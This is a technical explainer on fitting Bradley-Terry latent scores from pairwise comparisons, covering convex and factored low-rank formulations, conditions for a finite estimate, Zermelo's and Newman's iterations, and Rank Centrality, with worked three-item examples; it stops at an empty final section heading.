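# Estimating Latent Preference Scores from Pairwise Comparisons: Convex and Nonconvex Methods

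## Scores, comparisons and the two kinds of optimisation problem

Pairwise comparison measures preference or strength by asking which of two items is better. Chess games, wine tastings and votes between two chatbot replies produce this kind of data, and most people find a single comparison easier than ranking a long list. A statistical model turns the answers into a latent score for each item, an unobserved number written θ. Statisticians estimate the scores by minimising a function that measures how badly a candidate set of scores fits the answers.

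With one score per item, that function is easy to minimise. When every user has their own scores, the unknowns form a large table, and there are two common ways to fit it. The first is to solve a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, but this takes a lot of computation for large tables. The second is to solve a factored problem, which takes less computation but may have local minima that are not global. Much of the theory concerns when the two methods give the same answer.

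### From one choice to a probability

Suppose somebody chooses between items $i$ and $j$. In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that $i$ wins depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored item wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Each extra unit of score multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.72, since $\sigma(x)/(1-\sigma(x)) = e^x$.

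*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo was writing about chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Developers of language models now use the same formula to fit reward models, which are neural networks that score a response to a prompt.

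The model makes the strong assumption that score gaps add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. This makes sparse data usable, but it also limits what the model can describe. For example, no set of scores can reproduce rock-paper-scissors. As Fang and colleagues point out, $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, while the model has only $n-1$ free numbers. With ten items, 9 numbers must determine 45 probabilities.

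The $n$ scores contain only $n-1$ free numbers, because adding a constant to every score does not change the gaps between them. The scores (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) have identical gaps, so they give identical probabilities and cannot be distinguished from data, however much is collected. The usual remedy is to centre the scores by requiring them to sum to zero. Subtracting the mean turns both of these sets into (1, 0, −1). Fixing one item's score at zero also works. Neither convention affects a ranking or a predicted probability.

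### The log-likelihood and its curvature

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times people compared $i$ with $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the number of times $i$ won. If the answers are independent given the scores, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of everything observed) is, in the form that Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, use for repeated comparisons,

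$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i<j}\Big[w_{ij}\log\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) + (n_{ij}-w_{ij})\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the centred set of scores that makes $\ell$ as large as possible or, equivalently, makes $-\ell$ as small as possible.

A single pair with score gap $x$ and $w$ wins in $n$ comparisons contributes $n\log(1+e^x) - wx$ to $-\ell$. The first derivative of this term is $n\sigma(x) - w$, the expected number of wins minus the observed number. For one pair on its own, the best gap makes the two equal, so 7 wins out of 10 give $x = \log(7/3)$, about 0.85. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the second derivative of the term is $n\,\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$.

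Each comparison thus adds curvature $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is at most 1/4 because $p(1-p)$ peaks at $p = 1/2$. The curvature is always positive, so each term is convex in its gap. A gap is one score minus another, so the whole sum is convex in the scores.

But the curvature falls quickly as the gap between scores grows. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and under 0.007 at a gap of 5. Comparisons between badly mismatched items therefore carry little information about the size of the gap. A favourite with a lead of 5 loses on average 0.67 matches in a hundred, and one with a lead of 6 loses 0.25, so in either case a hundred matches will more often than not contain no upset. Han and colleagues show that if the highest and lowest true scores differ by $\kappa$, the curvature per comparison at those scores lies between $1/(4e^{\kappa})$ and 1/4. For $\kappa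 = 5$ the lower end is about 0.0017.

Convexity ensures that every local minimum is global, but not that a minimum exists. If an item has won all its comparisons, $-\ell$ keeps falling as its score rises, so there is no finite estimate.

### Tables of scores and low rank

A single list of scores gives every user the same preference probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) instead uses a score matrix $\Theta$ with one row per user and one column per item, so that user $u$ prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\sigma(\Theta_{ui} - \Theta_{uj})$. Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change that user's probabilities, and the constant can differ between rows, so the paper centres each row separately.

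Giving each user a separate score for every item creates many unknowns. With 1,000 users and 100 items, there are 99,000 free numbers after centring, and a user's answers to 20 questions cannot determine that user's 99 free scores on their own. Other users' answers help only if the rows of the score matrix have something in common. The usual assumption is that the matrix has low rank, which means that every row is a combination of a few shared patterns, and the rank is the number of patterns.

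A small case shows how to measure this. Take two users and items A, B and C, and fix C's score at zero for both users, which leaves one column for A and one for B. Consider two possible tables:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In $M_1$, both users score A and B one unit above C, so both rows are (1, 1) and the rank is 1. In $M_2$, the second user scores B one unit below C, so neither row is a multiple of the other and the rank is 2.

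The singular values of a matrix measure how large its patterns are. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) defines them as the square roots of the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm, written $\lVert M\rVert_*$, is their sum. For $M_1$ the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so the singular values are 2 and 0 and the nuclear norm is 2. For $M_2$ both eigenvalues are 2, so both singular values are about 1.41 and the nuclear norm is about 2.83. The squared entries sum to 4 in each table, so the nuclear norm is larger for $M_2$ only because the content of $M_2$ is spread over two patterns.

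Penalising the rank directly is difficult because rank jumps between whole numbers and is not convex. For example, the matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected. The nuclear norm is convex, and Recht and colleagues note that it is the best convex approximation to the rank among matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1.

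### The convex problem and the factored problem

The cheaper method rests on an identity. Any matrix $M$ is a product $UV^\top$ of two thinner matrices in many different ways, provided that $U$ and $V$ have at least as many columns as the rank of $M$. Write $\lVert U\rVert_F^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of $U$. Then

$$\lVert M\rVert_* = \min_{UV^\top = M} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert U\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V\rVert_F^2\big).$$

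For $M_1$, let $U$ and $V$ both be the column (1, 1). Half the sum of their squared entries is (2 + 2)/2 = 2, which equals the nuclear norm. Choosing $U$ = (2, 2) and $V$ = (½, ½) produces the same table, but half the sum of squares rises to 4.25.

Half the sum of two squared lengths is at least the product of the lengths, with equality only when the lengths are equal. For a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, the product of the lengths of $u$ and $v$ is the only non-zero singular value, so it is also the nuclear norm. When $U$ and $V$ have several columns, $M = UV^\top$ is a sum of such matrices, and the nuclear norm of a sum is at most the sum of the nuclear norms. Half the sum of the squared column lengths of $U$ and $V$ is therefore at least $\lVert M\rVert_*$ for every factorisation. The two are equal when the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the singular vectors of $M$, each scaled by the square root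 of its singular value.

Let $L(M)$ be the negative log-likelihood of all the users' answers as a function of a $d_1 \times d_2$ table $M$, and let $\lambda > 0$ set the strength of the penalty. The search rank $r$ is the number of columns allowed in $U$ and $V$.

| | Convex problem | Factored problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | $L(M) + \lambda\lVert M\rVert_*$ | $L(UV^\top) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert U\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V\rVert_F^2\big)$ |
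| Unknowns | one $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix $M$ | $U$ ($d_1 \times r$) and $V$ ($d_2 \times r$) |
| Numbers to store | $d_1 d_2$ | $r(d_1 + d_2)$ |
| Main cost of a step | a singular value decomposition | multiplication by thin matrices |
| Convex? | yes, if $L$ is | no |

*Geometry of Factored Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Li, Zhu and Tang, 2017) and *Burer-Monteiro factorizability of nuclear norm regularized optimization* (Ouyang, Pong and Yue, 2025) both study this pair of problems for general losses. The factored version is also called the Burer-Monteiro form. The table $M$ can hold differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. Fan and colleagues give it one column for each pair of items, so 100 items produce 4,950 columns.

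In a large recommendation system, the two factors take far less memory than the full table. With a million users and a million items, the table has $10^{12}$ numbers, which take about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. With $r = 10$, the factors have 20 million numbers, which take 160 megabytes.

Running time matters as much. The nuclear norm has kinks wherever a singular value reaches zero, so ordinary gradient descent can't be applied to it directly. A standard solver takes a gradient step on $L$, computes the singular value decomposition of the result (its singular values and their associated patterns), subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the time this decomposition takes is cubic in the dimensions. Li and colleagues report that even fast first-order methods have to repeat it at every iteration, and that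 it is their main bottleneck.

The factored objective is smooth whenever $L$ is. Its gradients with respect to $U$ and $V$ are $\nabla L(M)V + \lambda U$ and $\nabla L(M)^\top U + \lambda V$, where $M = UV^\top$. If $M$ holds scores, each user answer affects only two entries of $\nabla L$, so the work per gradient step is roughly proportional to $r$ times the number of answers, plus $r(d_1 + d_2)$ for the penalty.

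The factored problem is not convex, because $U$ multiplies $V$. To see this in the simplest case, let the table be a single number $m$, with loss $\frac12(m-2)^2$ and $\lambda = 1$. The convex problem is to minimise $\frac12(m-2)^2 + |m|$, which has its minimum value of 1.5 at $m = 1$. The factored problem is to minimise $\frac12(uv-2)^2 + \frac12(u^2+v^2)$, which reaches the same value at both $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Halfway between these points, at $(0, 0)$, the value is 2, but a convex function can never be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at $(0, 0)$ is also zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move, even though any small step towards $(1, 1)$ lowers the objective.

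Larger tables have many more such duplicates. Rotating the columns of $U$ and $V$ by the same orthogonal matrix changes neither the product $UV^\top$ nor the penalty, so solutions of the factored problem come in families, and the average of two solutions from the same family is usually not a solution. This is harmless in itself, since every member of a family gives the same table of scores. If $r$ is at least the smallest rank found among the solutions of the convex problem, every global minimum of the factored problem yields a solution of the convex one. However, a local method such as gradient descent may not reach a global minimum, depending on the loss and the search rank.

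### Three meanings of heterogeneity

Papers on this subject use "heterogeneity" to mean three different things, which need different remedies. Suppose 60% of the answers in a dataset favour A over B.

Han and colleagues mean uneven sampling of pairs. People may have compared some pairs hundreds of times and others never. This affects the counts $n_{ij}$ but not the winning probabilities. The precision of the observed shares varies with the counts. A 60% share has a standard error of about 22 percentage points if it comes from 5 independent answers, and of 0.7 points if it comes from 5,000.

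Fan and colleagues are referring to users with different preferences. The 60% could then be an average over one group that nearly always picks A and another that nearly always picks B. A single score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, reproduces the average but does not describe anyone in either group. Collecting more answers does not fix this, but using a score matrix can.

The word can also refer to annotators who share the same preferences but answer with different reliability. If attentive people pick A 90% of the time and three quarters of all answers are coin tosses, the share for A is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, which is again 60%. One simple model multiplies every score gap by a factor specific to the annotator, near zero for a careless one. The centred rows of the score matrix are then all multiples of a single row, so such differences in reliability leave the rank at 1, whereas two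 users who rank the items in unrelated orders raise it to 2.

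## One score per item: a small tournament fitted by hand

Suppose people compare three items, A, B and C, in pairs, with four comparisons per pair. A beats B 3–1, B beats C 3–1, and A and C tie 2–2. Each item takes part in eight comparisons, of which A wins 5, B wins 4 and C wins 3. The results are in tension because A looks better than B and B looks better than C, but A only ties with C.

### Matching expected wins to observed wins

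The rule for a single pair, that expected wins equal observed wins, carries over to each item in a larger tournament. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly changes the gap between $i$ and every opponent by the same amount, so the derivative of $-\ell$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is the sum of the derivatives for all of $i$'s pairs. That sum is $i$'s expected total of wins minus its observed total $W_i$. At the minimum it is zero, which gives one equation per item:

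$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) = W_i .$$

A has one win more than B and C has one fewer, so it is natural to try scores of the form $(s, 0, -s)$. B's equation then reads $4\sigma(-s) + 4\sigma(s) = 4$, which is true for every $s$. A's equation is

$$4\sigma(s) + 4\sigma(2s) = 5,$$

and C's is the same equation rearranged. Writing $x = e^s$ and clearing fractions turns it into $3x^3 - x^2 - x - 5 = 0$. The only positive root is $x \approx 1.409$, so $s \approx 0.343$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore 0.343 for A, 0 for B and −0.343 for C.

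The equations contain each item's total wins and the number of comparisons per pair, but not who beat whom. Suppose instead that A had split 2–2 with B, B had split 2–2 with C, and A had beaten C 3–1. The totals would again be 5, 4 and 3, so the scores would be the same, although this tournament contains no contradiction.

### What the single scale costs

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate | Observed wins | Expected wins |
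|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 0.585 | 3 | 2.34 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.585 | 3 | 2.34 |
| A over C | 0.50 | 0.665 | 2 | 2.66 |

The model has only two free parameters to fit three win rates, and here it matches none of them exactly. Taken alone, each 3–1 result implies a gap of $\log 3$, about 1.10. Adding the two gaps would give A a 90% chance of beating C, but A won only 50% of their direct comparisons. The fitted scores therefore keep A ahead of C, but with gaps between neighbours smaller than $\log 3$.

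The errors form a cycle. A has 0.66 more wins over B than expected, B has 0.66 more over C, and C has 0.66 more over A. Each item's surplus against one opponent cancels its deficit against the other, so the fit matches each item's total wins but not the results within each pair. If the cycle is real and not due to chance, more comparisons will not correct the forecast for A against C.

Twelve comparisons are too few to tell whether the misfit is real. The log-likelihood is −7.98 at the fitted scores and −7.27 if each pair has its own win rate. Twice the difference is 1.42, and by the usual chi-squared approximation a misfit at least that large would occur about 23% of the time even if the Bradley-Terry model were true. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the statistic would be 14.2 and the probability about 0.0002. The scores are also uncertain. The curvature of $-\ell$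 gives the gap between A and C a standard error of about 0.85, larger than the gap of 0.69.

### An item that has never lost

If we add an item D that beats C once and has no other comparisons, its equation is $\sigma(\theta_D - \theta_C) = 1$, which no finite gap satisfies. This result contributes $\log(1 + e^{-(\theta_D - \theta_C)})$ to $-\ell$. The contribution is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, so a larger gap always fits slightly better. As D's score goes to infinity, the gaps between A, B and C approach their three-item values, and $-\ell$ approaches 7.98 without reaching it.

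D would rank first because of one win over C, the weakest item. If D then lost once to C, its record would be 1–1 and its best score would fall from infinity to −0.343, tying it with C for last place.

In 1957, Lester Ford Jr. gave the general condition for a finite estimate. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) uses a form of it that requires that, however the items are divided into two non-empty groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of every comparison, a path of arrows must lead from every item to every other, a property called strong connection. In the example, arrows run both ways between A, B and C, but none leads to D.

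To see that the condition is necessary, suppose a group has never lost to anyone outside it. Raising all its members' scores by the same amount keeps the gaps between them unchanged and makes each of their wins over outsiders more probable, so no finite set of scores is best. If the group has never played an outsider, the same shift doesn't change the probability of any observed result, so the difference between the two groups' scores is arbitrary. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data from such a disconnected design can rank items in one group against items in the other. The same problem arises with reward models.

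Ford's condition is also sufficient for a minimum to exist. Sort the $n$ items by score, and let $R$ be the distance from top to bottom. At least one gap between neighbours is $R/(n-1)$ or more. Under Ford's condition, some item below that gap has beaten some item above it, and that upset alone adds at least $R/(n-1)$ to $-\ell$. So $-\ell$ grows without bound as $R$ does, and a minimum exists. It is unique among centred scores because, when the comparison graph is connected, $-\ell$ has positive curvature in every direction except the one that shifts all scores equally.

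Ford's condition depends on the outcomes, so an analyst planning a study can only estimate the chance of meeting it. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) gives a bound for connected comparison graphs. If people compare each linked pair at least $L$ times and the winning odds between any two items are at most $k$ to 1, the condition fails with probability at most $n(n-1)\,(k/(1+k))^L$. For three items and odds of at most 2 to 1, the bound is above 1 when $L = 4$, so it is uninformative, but it is about 0.002 when $L = 20$.

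Bong and Rinaldo's bound covers sparse graphs with many items. It uses the second-smallest eigenvalue of the expected Hessian of $-\ell$ per comparison, which is zero if the graph is disconnected. If this eigenvalue is at least $2\log n/N$ for $n$ items and $N$ comparisons, the condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{n}$. This bound is 2% for 10,000 items, but for four items it is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

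### A quadratic penalty and its bias

One remedy is to make large scores costly by minimising

$$-\ell(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The penalty grows without limit as any score does, and it adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, so a unique finite minimum exists for any data. The rule for each item becomes

$$W_i - \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \lambda\theta_i .$$

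An item with a positive score now has more wins than the fit expects, and an item with a negative score has fewer. Adding the equations for all items also shows that the scores sum to zero, so there is no need to centre them separately. For the four-item tournament, solving these equations numerically gives:

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | D | Fitted chance that D beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.49 | −0.83 | −1.18 | 2.49 | 0.95 |
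| 0.1 | −0.06 | −0.39 | −0.76 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.42 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

D's score is finite, but its size depends mostly on $\lambda$. Across the table, the gap between D and A ranges from 0.15 to 2.98, while the gap between A and C stays between 0.59 and 0.70 because those items each appear in eight comparisons. D ranks first at all three settings, so the penalty reduces its lead without eliminating it.

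The penalty biases all scores towards zero, including those that could be estimated without it. In the original tournament without D, $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers A's score from 0.343 to 0.331, and $\lambda = 1$ lowers it to 0.253. In a direction where the data contribute curvature $h$, the penalty multiplies the estimate by roughly $h/(h+\lambda)$. Here $h$ is about 2.75, so the factor is 0.96 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.73 for $\lambda = 1$. Curvature grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so for a fixed $\lambda$ the bias shrinks as comparisons are added. It remains largest for items with few comparisons or very lopsided results.

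Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, prefers a different penalty, equivalent to giving every item one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary opponent with score zero. These extra results link every item to every other in both directions, so Ford's condition always holds. For scores near zero, this penalty acts like the quadratic one with $\lambda = 1/2$, but it grows more slowly for scores far from zero, so it pulls those scores toward zero less strongly.

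Another option is to bound the scores. This also guarantees a finite estimate, but D's estimated score would then equal whatever bound the analyst picked, and Bong and Rinaldo object that in many settings nobody knows a suitable value.

### Zermelo's iteration and Newman's variant

Most tournaments are too large for a guess and a cubic equation. Zermelo's method of 1929 works with strengths $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}$, in terms of which $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$. Rearranging the rule for expected wins gives the update

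$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)} .$$

All three strengths start at 1. Every denominator is then $4/2 + 4/2 = 4$, so the new strengths are 5/4, 4/4 and 3/4, or 1.25, 1 and 0.75. Putting these back into the formula gives 1.32, 0.98 and 0.70. After centring, their logarithms are 0.311, 0.015 and −0.326, and further passes bring them to 0.343, 0 and −0.343.

Hunter explains why this works by treating it as a minorisation-maximisation (MM) algorithm. The terms $-\log(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ in the log-likelihood tie the strengths together. The algorithm replaces each of these terms with its tangent line at the current strengths, which touches the curve there and lies below it everywhere else. The resulting function splits into a separate problem for each item, and its maximum is exactly Zermelo's update. Since this function equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths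 and never exceeds it, any update that raises the function also raises the log-likelihood. In the example, the first pass raises the log-likelihood from −8.318 to −8.002, and the maximum is −7.980.

Newman rearranges the same equation differently, separating wins from losses:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \Big(\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,p_{ji}\Big)\Big/\Big(\sum_{j} \frac{w_{ji}}{\pi_i+\pi_j}\Big) .$$

Here $w_{ji}$ counts $i$'s losses to $j$, and $p_{ji} = \pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$ is the probability of such a loss at the current strengths. Each update changes one item's strength, using the latest strengths of the others. From equal strengths, the first update sets A to $2.5/1.5 = 1.67$. The update for B uses A's new value and gives 1.31, and the update for C uses both new values and gives 0.89. Newman proves that each update raises the log-likelihood unless it leaves the strength unchanged, so the method reaches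 the same maximum whenever one exists.

In Newman's tests on simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's iteration needed an average of 1,270 passes and the new one needed 12. The advantage varies a good deal in real data. Ranking 9,097 photographs by apparent age took 911 passes with Zermelo's iteration and 22 with the new one, but ranking 32 American football teams took 49 and 15. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to comparisons of more than two items and reports speed-ups of roughly 5 to 400 times in tests.

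Adding the imaginary win and loss slowed both methods on the football data, to 19,200 and 6,000 passes. This is probably because the real results don't constrain the common level of all the scores, so only the imaginary ones do. With 35,741 real plays and only two imaginary ones per team, that constraint is very weak.

The two methods also behave differently when Ford's condition fails. D has no losses, so Newman's denominator is zero and D's strength becomes infinite at the first update. Zermelo's update for D simplifies to $\pi_D^{\text{new}} = \pi_D + \pi_C$. If C's strength stays roughly constant, D's score grows only with the logarithm of the number of passes. After a thousand passes the gap between D and C is about 6.9 and grows by about 0.001 per pass, so a loose stopping rule could end the iteration even though the gap has no finite limit.

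### Gradient descent and Newton's method

Gradient descent updates the scores directly by adding to each one a fixed multiple, the step size, of observed wins minus expected wins. When all scores are zero, each item has 4 expected wins, so the differences are 1, 0 and −1. With a step size of 1/3, the first update gives scores of 0.333, 0 and −0.333. A step size of 1 overshoots, and A's score goes to 1, then −0.45, then 1.83.

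Newton's method uses the curvature to choose each step, by solving a system of linear equations. In this symmetrical tournament, the curvature at equal scores is 3 in every centred direction, so Newton's first step matches that of gradient descent with step size 1/3. Newton's second step uses the curvature at the updated scores and gives 0.3430, correct to four decimal places.

| Pass | Zermelo, all at once | Newman, one at a time | Gradient descent, step 1/3 | Newton |
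|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245, 0.022, −0.266 | 0.291, 0.049, −0.340 | 0.333, 0, −0.333 | 0.333, 0, −0.333 |
| 2 | 0.311, 0.015, −0.326 | 0.350, −0.006, −0.343 | 0.342, 0, −0.342 | 0.343, 0, −0.343 |
| 3 | 0.332, 0.007, −0.339 | 0.342, 0.001, −0.343 | 0.343, 0, −0.343 | 0.343, 0, −0.343 |

Newton's method can fail from a bad starting point, where the curve is nearly flat and the computed step is far too long. If one item wins 7 of 10 comparisons against another, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 0.85, but Newton's method started at a gap of 3 moves to −2.6 and then to 7.1. The usual safeguard is to halve the step until the objective falls.

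A more basic limit of Newton's method is the time per step, which according to Newman grows with the cube of the number of items, while a pass of the iterations above takes time proportional to the number of comparisons. For small problems, Newton's method is typically the fastest. It is also the easiest to obtain, because the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression in which each comparison has +1 in one item's column and −1 in the other's. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes fitting it with standard software for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

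### How the comparison graph affects speed

Each item's update uses only the scores of its direct opponents. If two large groups of items have few comparisons between them, the scores within each group settle relative to one another long before the difference between the groups does. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that the convergence rate depends crucially on the comparison graph's algebraic connectivity, which is close to zero when the graph nearly falls into two parts. It also proves that Zermelo's iteration is as fast as gradient descent with the best fixed step size, up to a constant factor.

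In a July 2026 analysis, Han and colleagues examine why Newman's version is faster. They study a family of iterations with a parameter $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives Zermelo's iteration and $\alpha = 0$ gives Newman's. For each iteration, they derive a local convergence factor, the number by which each pass multiplies the remaining error once the strengths are near the solution. A factor of 0.5 halves the error, and a factor above 1 moves the iteration away from the solution.

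The order of updating matters as much as $\alpha$. If there are only two items and A has beaten B 3–1, Newman's formula reduces to $\pi_A^{\text{new}} = 3\pi_B$ and $\pi_B^{\text{new}} = \pi_A/3$. Updating both at once from strengths of 1 gives 3 and 1/3, a ratio of 9. The next pass returns both strengths to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Updating A first gives 3, and updating B from that new value gives 3/3 = 1, so the ratio reaches its correct value of 3 after a single pass.

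Han and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time updates have a factor below 1 for every $\alpha \ge 0$ when Ford's condition holds. Simultaneous updates have no such guarantee for $\alpha < 1$. They can fail on bipartite graphs, where the items form two groups and every comparison is between the groups, as when students attempt test questions.

The proof that $\alpha = 0$ is the best choice is much narrower. It applies to one-at-a-time updates on bipartite graphs, with the whole of one group updated before the other, and with the outcomes replaced by their expected values under the model. For other graphs the evidence is experimental. One set of simulations used 500 items, 100 comparisons per linked pair and a wide spread of strengths, and gave these factors:

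| Comparison graph | Zermelo, all at once | Zermelo, one at a time | Newman, all at once | Newman, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links spread evenly | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.376 | 0.149 |
| Two clusters, few links between | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.707 |
| Nearly bipartite | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

At these rates, Newman's one-at-a-time version needs about 8 passes to reduce the error a millionfold on the even graph and 40 on the clustered one, while Zermelo's needs about 85 and 147. Clustering slows both methods and removes much of Newman's advantage. On the nearly bipartite graph, almost all of the gain comes from updating one item at a time.

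Real data followed the same pattern. Records of 136,935 professional tennis matches since 1980 behaved like the clustered graph, probably because players from different generations rarely played each other. Answers to online mathematics problems behaved like the nearly bipartite graph.

These factors describe only how fast each method converges near the solution. The problem is convex, and under Ford's condition only one centred set of scores makes every item's expected wins equal its observed wins. Zermelo's iteration, Newman's iteration, gradient descent and Newton's method can all stop only at those scores, so once they converge, the choice between them affects only the running time. If two programs report different scores for the same tournament, one of them stopped too early, or they use different penalties or centring conventions.

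## Many items, few and uneven comparisons

A collection of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so a study that collects a few thousand comparisons leaves nearly all of them untested. The Bradley-Terry model still gives a score gap for every pair by adding up gaps along chains of compared items, but the errors add up too. Accuracy therefore depends on which pairs people compare and how often.

It also depends on the measure of error. Even when the average error is small, one score can be very wrong and put a mediocre item in first place. Ranking theorists therefore focus on the entrywise error, the largest error among all the estimated scores.

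### How many pairs a random design needs

The simplest large design links each pair of the $n$ items independently with probability $p$ and compares each linked pair $L$ times. Each item then has about $np$ opponents and $npL$ comparisons, and the whole study has about $n^2pL/2$ comparisons.

An item has no comparisons with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}$, or about $e^{-np}$, so the expected number of such items is about $ne^{-np}$. This equals 1 when $p = \log n/n$. For 1,000 items, that threshold is 0.0069, or 6.9 opponents per item on average. The expected number of items with no comparisons is about 32 at half that probability and 0.001 at twice that probability. Raising $L$ does not reduce this number, because it only adds comparisons to pairs that already have some.

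Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, note that if $p$ is below $\log n/n$ by any fixed percentage, the comparison graph is almost certainly disconnected once $n$ is large. No method can then rank all the items. The threshold is low, at about 3,450 linked pairs for 1,000 items, or 0.7% of all pairs.

### A random walk that moves towards winners

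*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) proposes a well-known alternative to maximum likelihood for this kind of data. It uses a spectral method, which computes the scores from an eigenvector of a matrix. The matrix describes a random walk over the items that tends to move to items that have beaten the current one.

Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between $i$ and $j$ that $i$ won. From item $i$, the walker moves to opponent $j$ with probability $P_{ij} = y_{ji}/d$ and otherwise stays put. The constant $d$ must be at least the largest number of opponents any item has, so that the probabilities of leaving an item sum to at most 1. Over many steps, the share of time the walker spends on each item converges to a stationary distribution $q$, and the estimated score of item $i$ is $\log q_i$ after centring.

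To see why this works, suppose every observed share equals its true probability, so that $y_{ji} = \pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$ with strengths $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}$. If the walker's time on each item is proportional to its strength, the flows from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$ are both proportional to $\pi_i\pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. The flows cancel for every pair, so the distribution doesn't change between steps. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) adds that a connected graph has only one such distribution. It computes this distribution by power iteration, which starts with the uniform distribution and repeatedly applies the transition probabilities.

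In the three-item tournament, A beat B 3–1, B beat C 3–1, and A and C tied 2–2. Each item has two opponents, so $d = 2$ is large enough, and the transition probabilities are:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If A, B and C start with shares of one third each, the first step gives them 0.417, 0.333 and 0.250, and the second gives 0.448, 0.313 and 0.240. The shares converge to exactly 17/37, 11/37 and 9/37, or about 0.459, 0.297 and 0.243. The centred logarithms of these limits are 0.357, −0.078 and −0.279, compared with maximum-likelihood scores of 0.343, 0 and −0.343.

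The two methods disagree because they weight the results differently. Setting the flow into item $i$ equal to the flow out of it gives

$$\sum_j (q_i+q_j)\Big(y_{ij} - \frac{q_i}{q_i+q_j}\Big) = 0,$$

where the sum runs over $i$'s opponents. The second bracket is the observed win share minus the fitted one. With equally many comparisons per linked pair, maximum likelihood also makes these differences sum to zero, but it gives them equal weight. The walk gives more weight to pairs of strong items. It therefore matters who beat whom, and not only how many wins each item has. If A and B had split 2–2, B and C had split 2–2 and A had beaten C 3–1, the maximum-likelihood scores would be unchanged, but the walk would give 0.327, 0.039 and −0.366.

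An item that has never lost causes trouble here too. The walker can enter it but never leave, so it eventually spends all its time there, and the item's estimated lead over the others is infinite.

### Entrywise error and the top K

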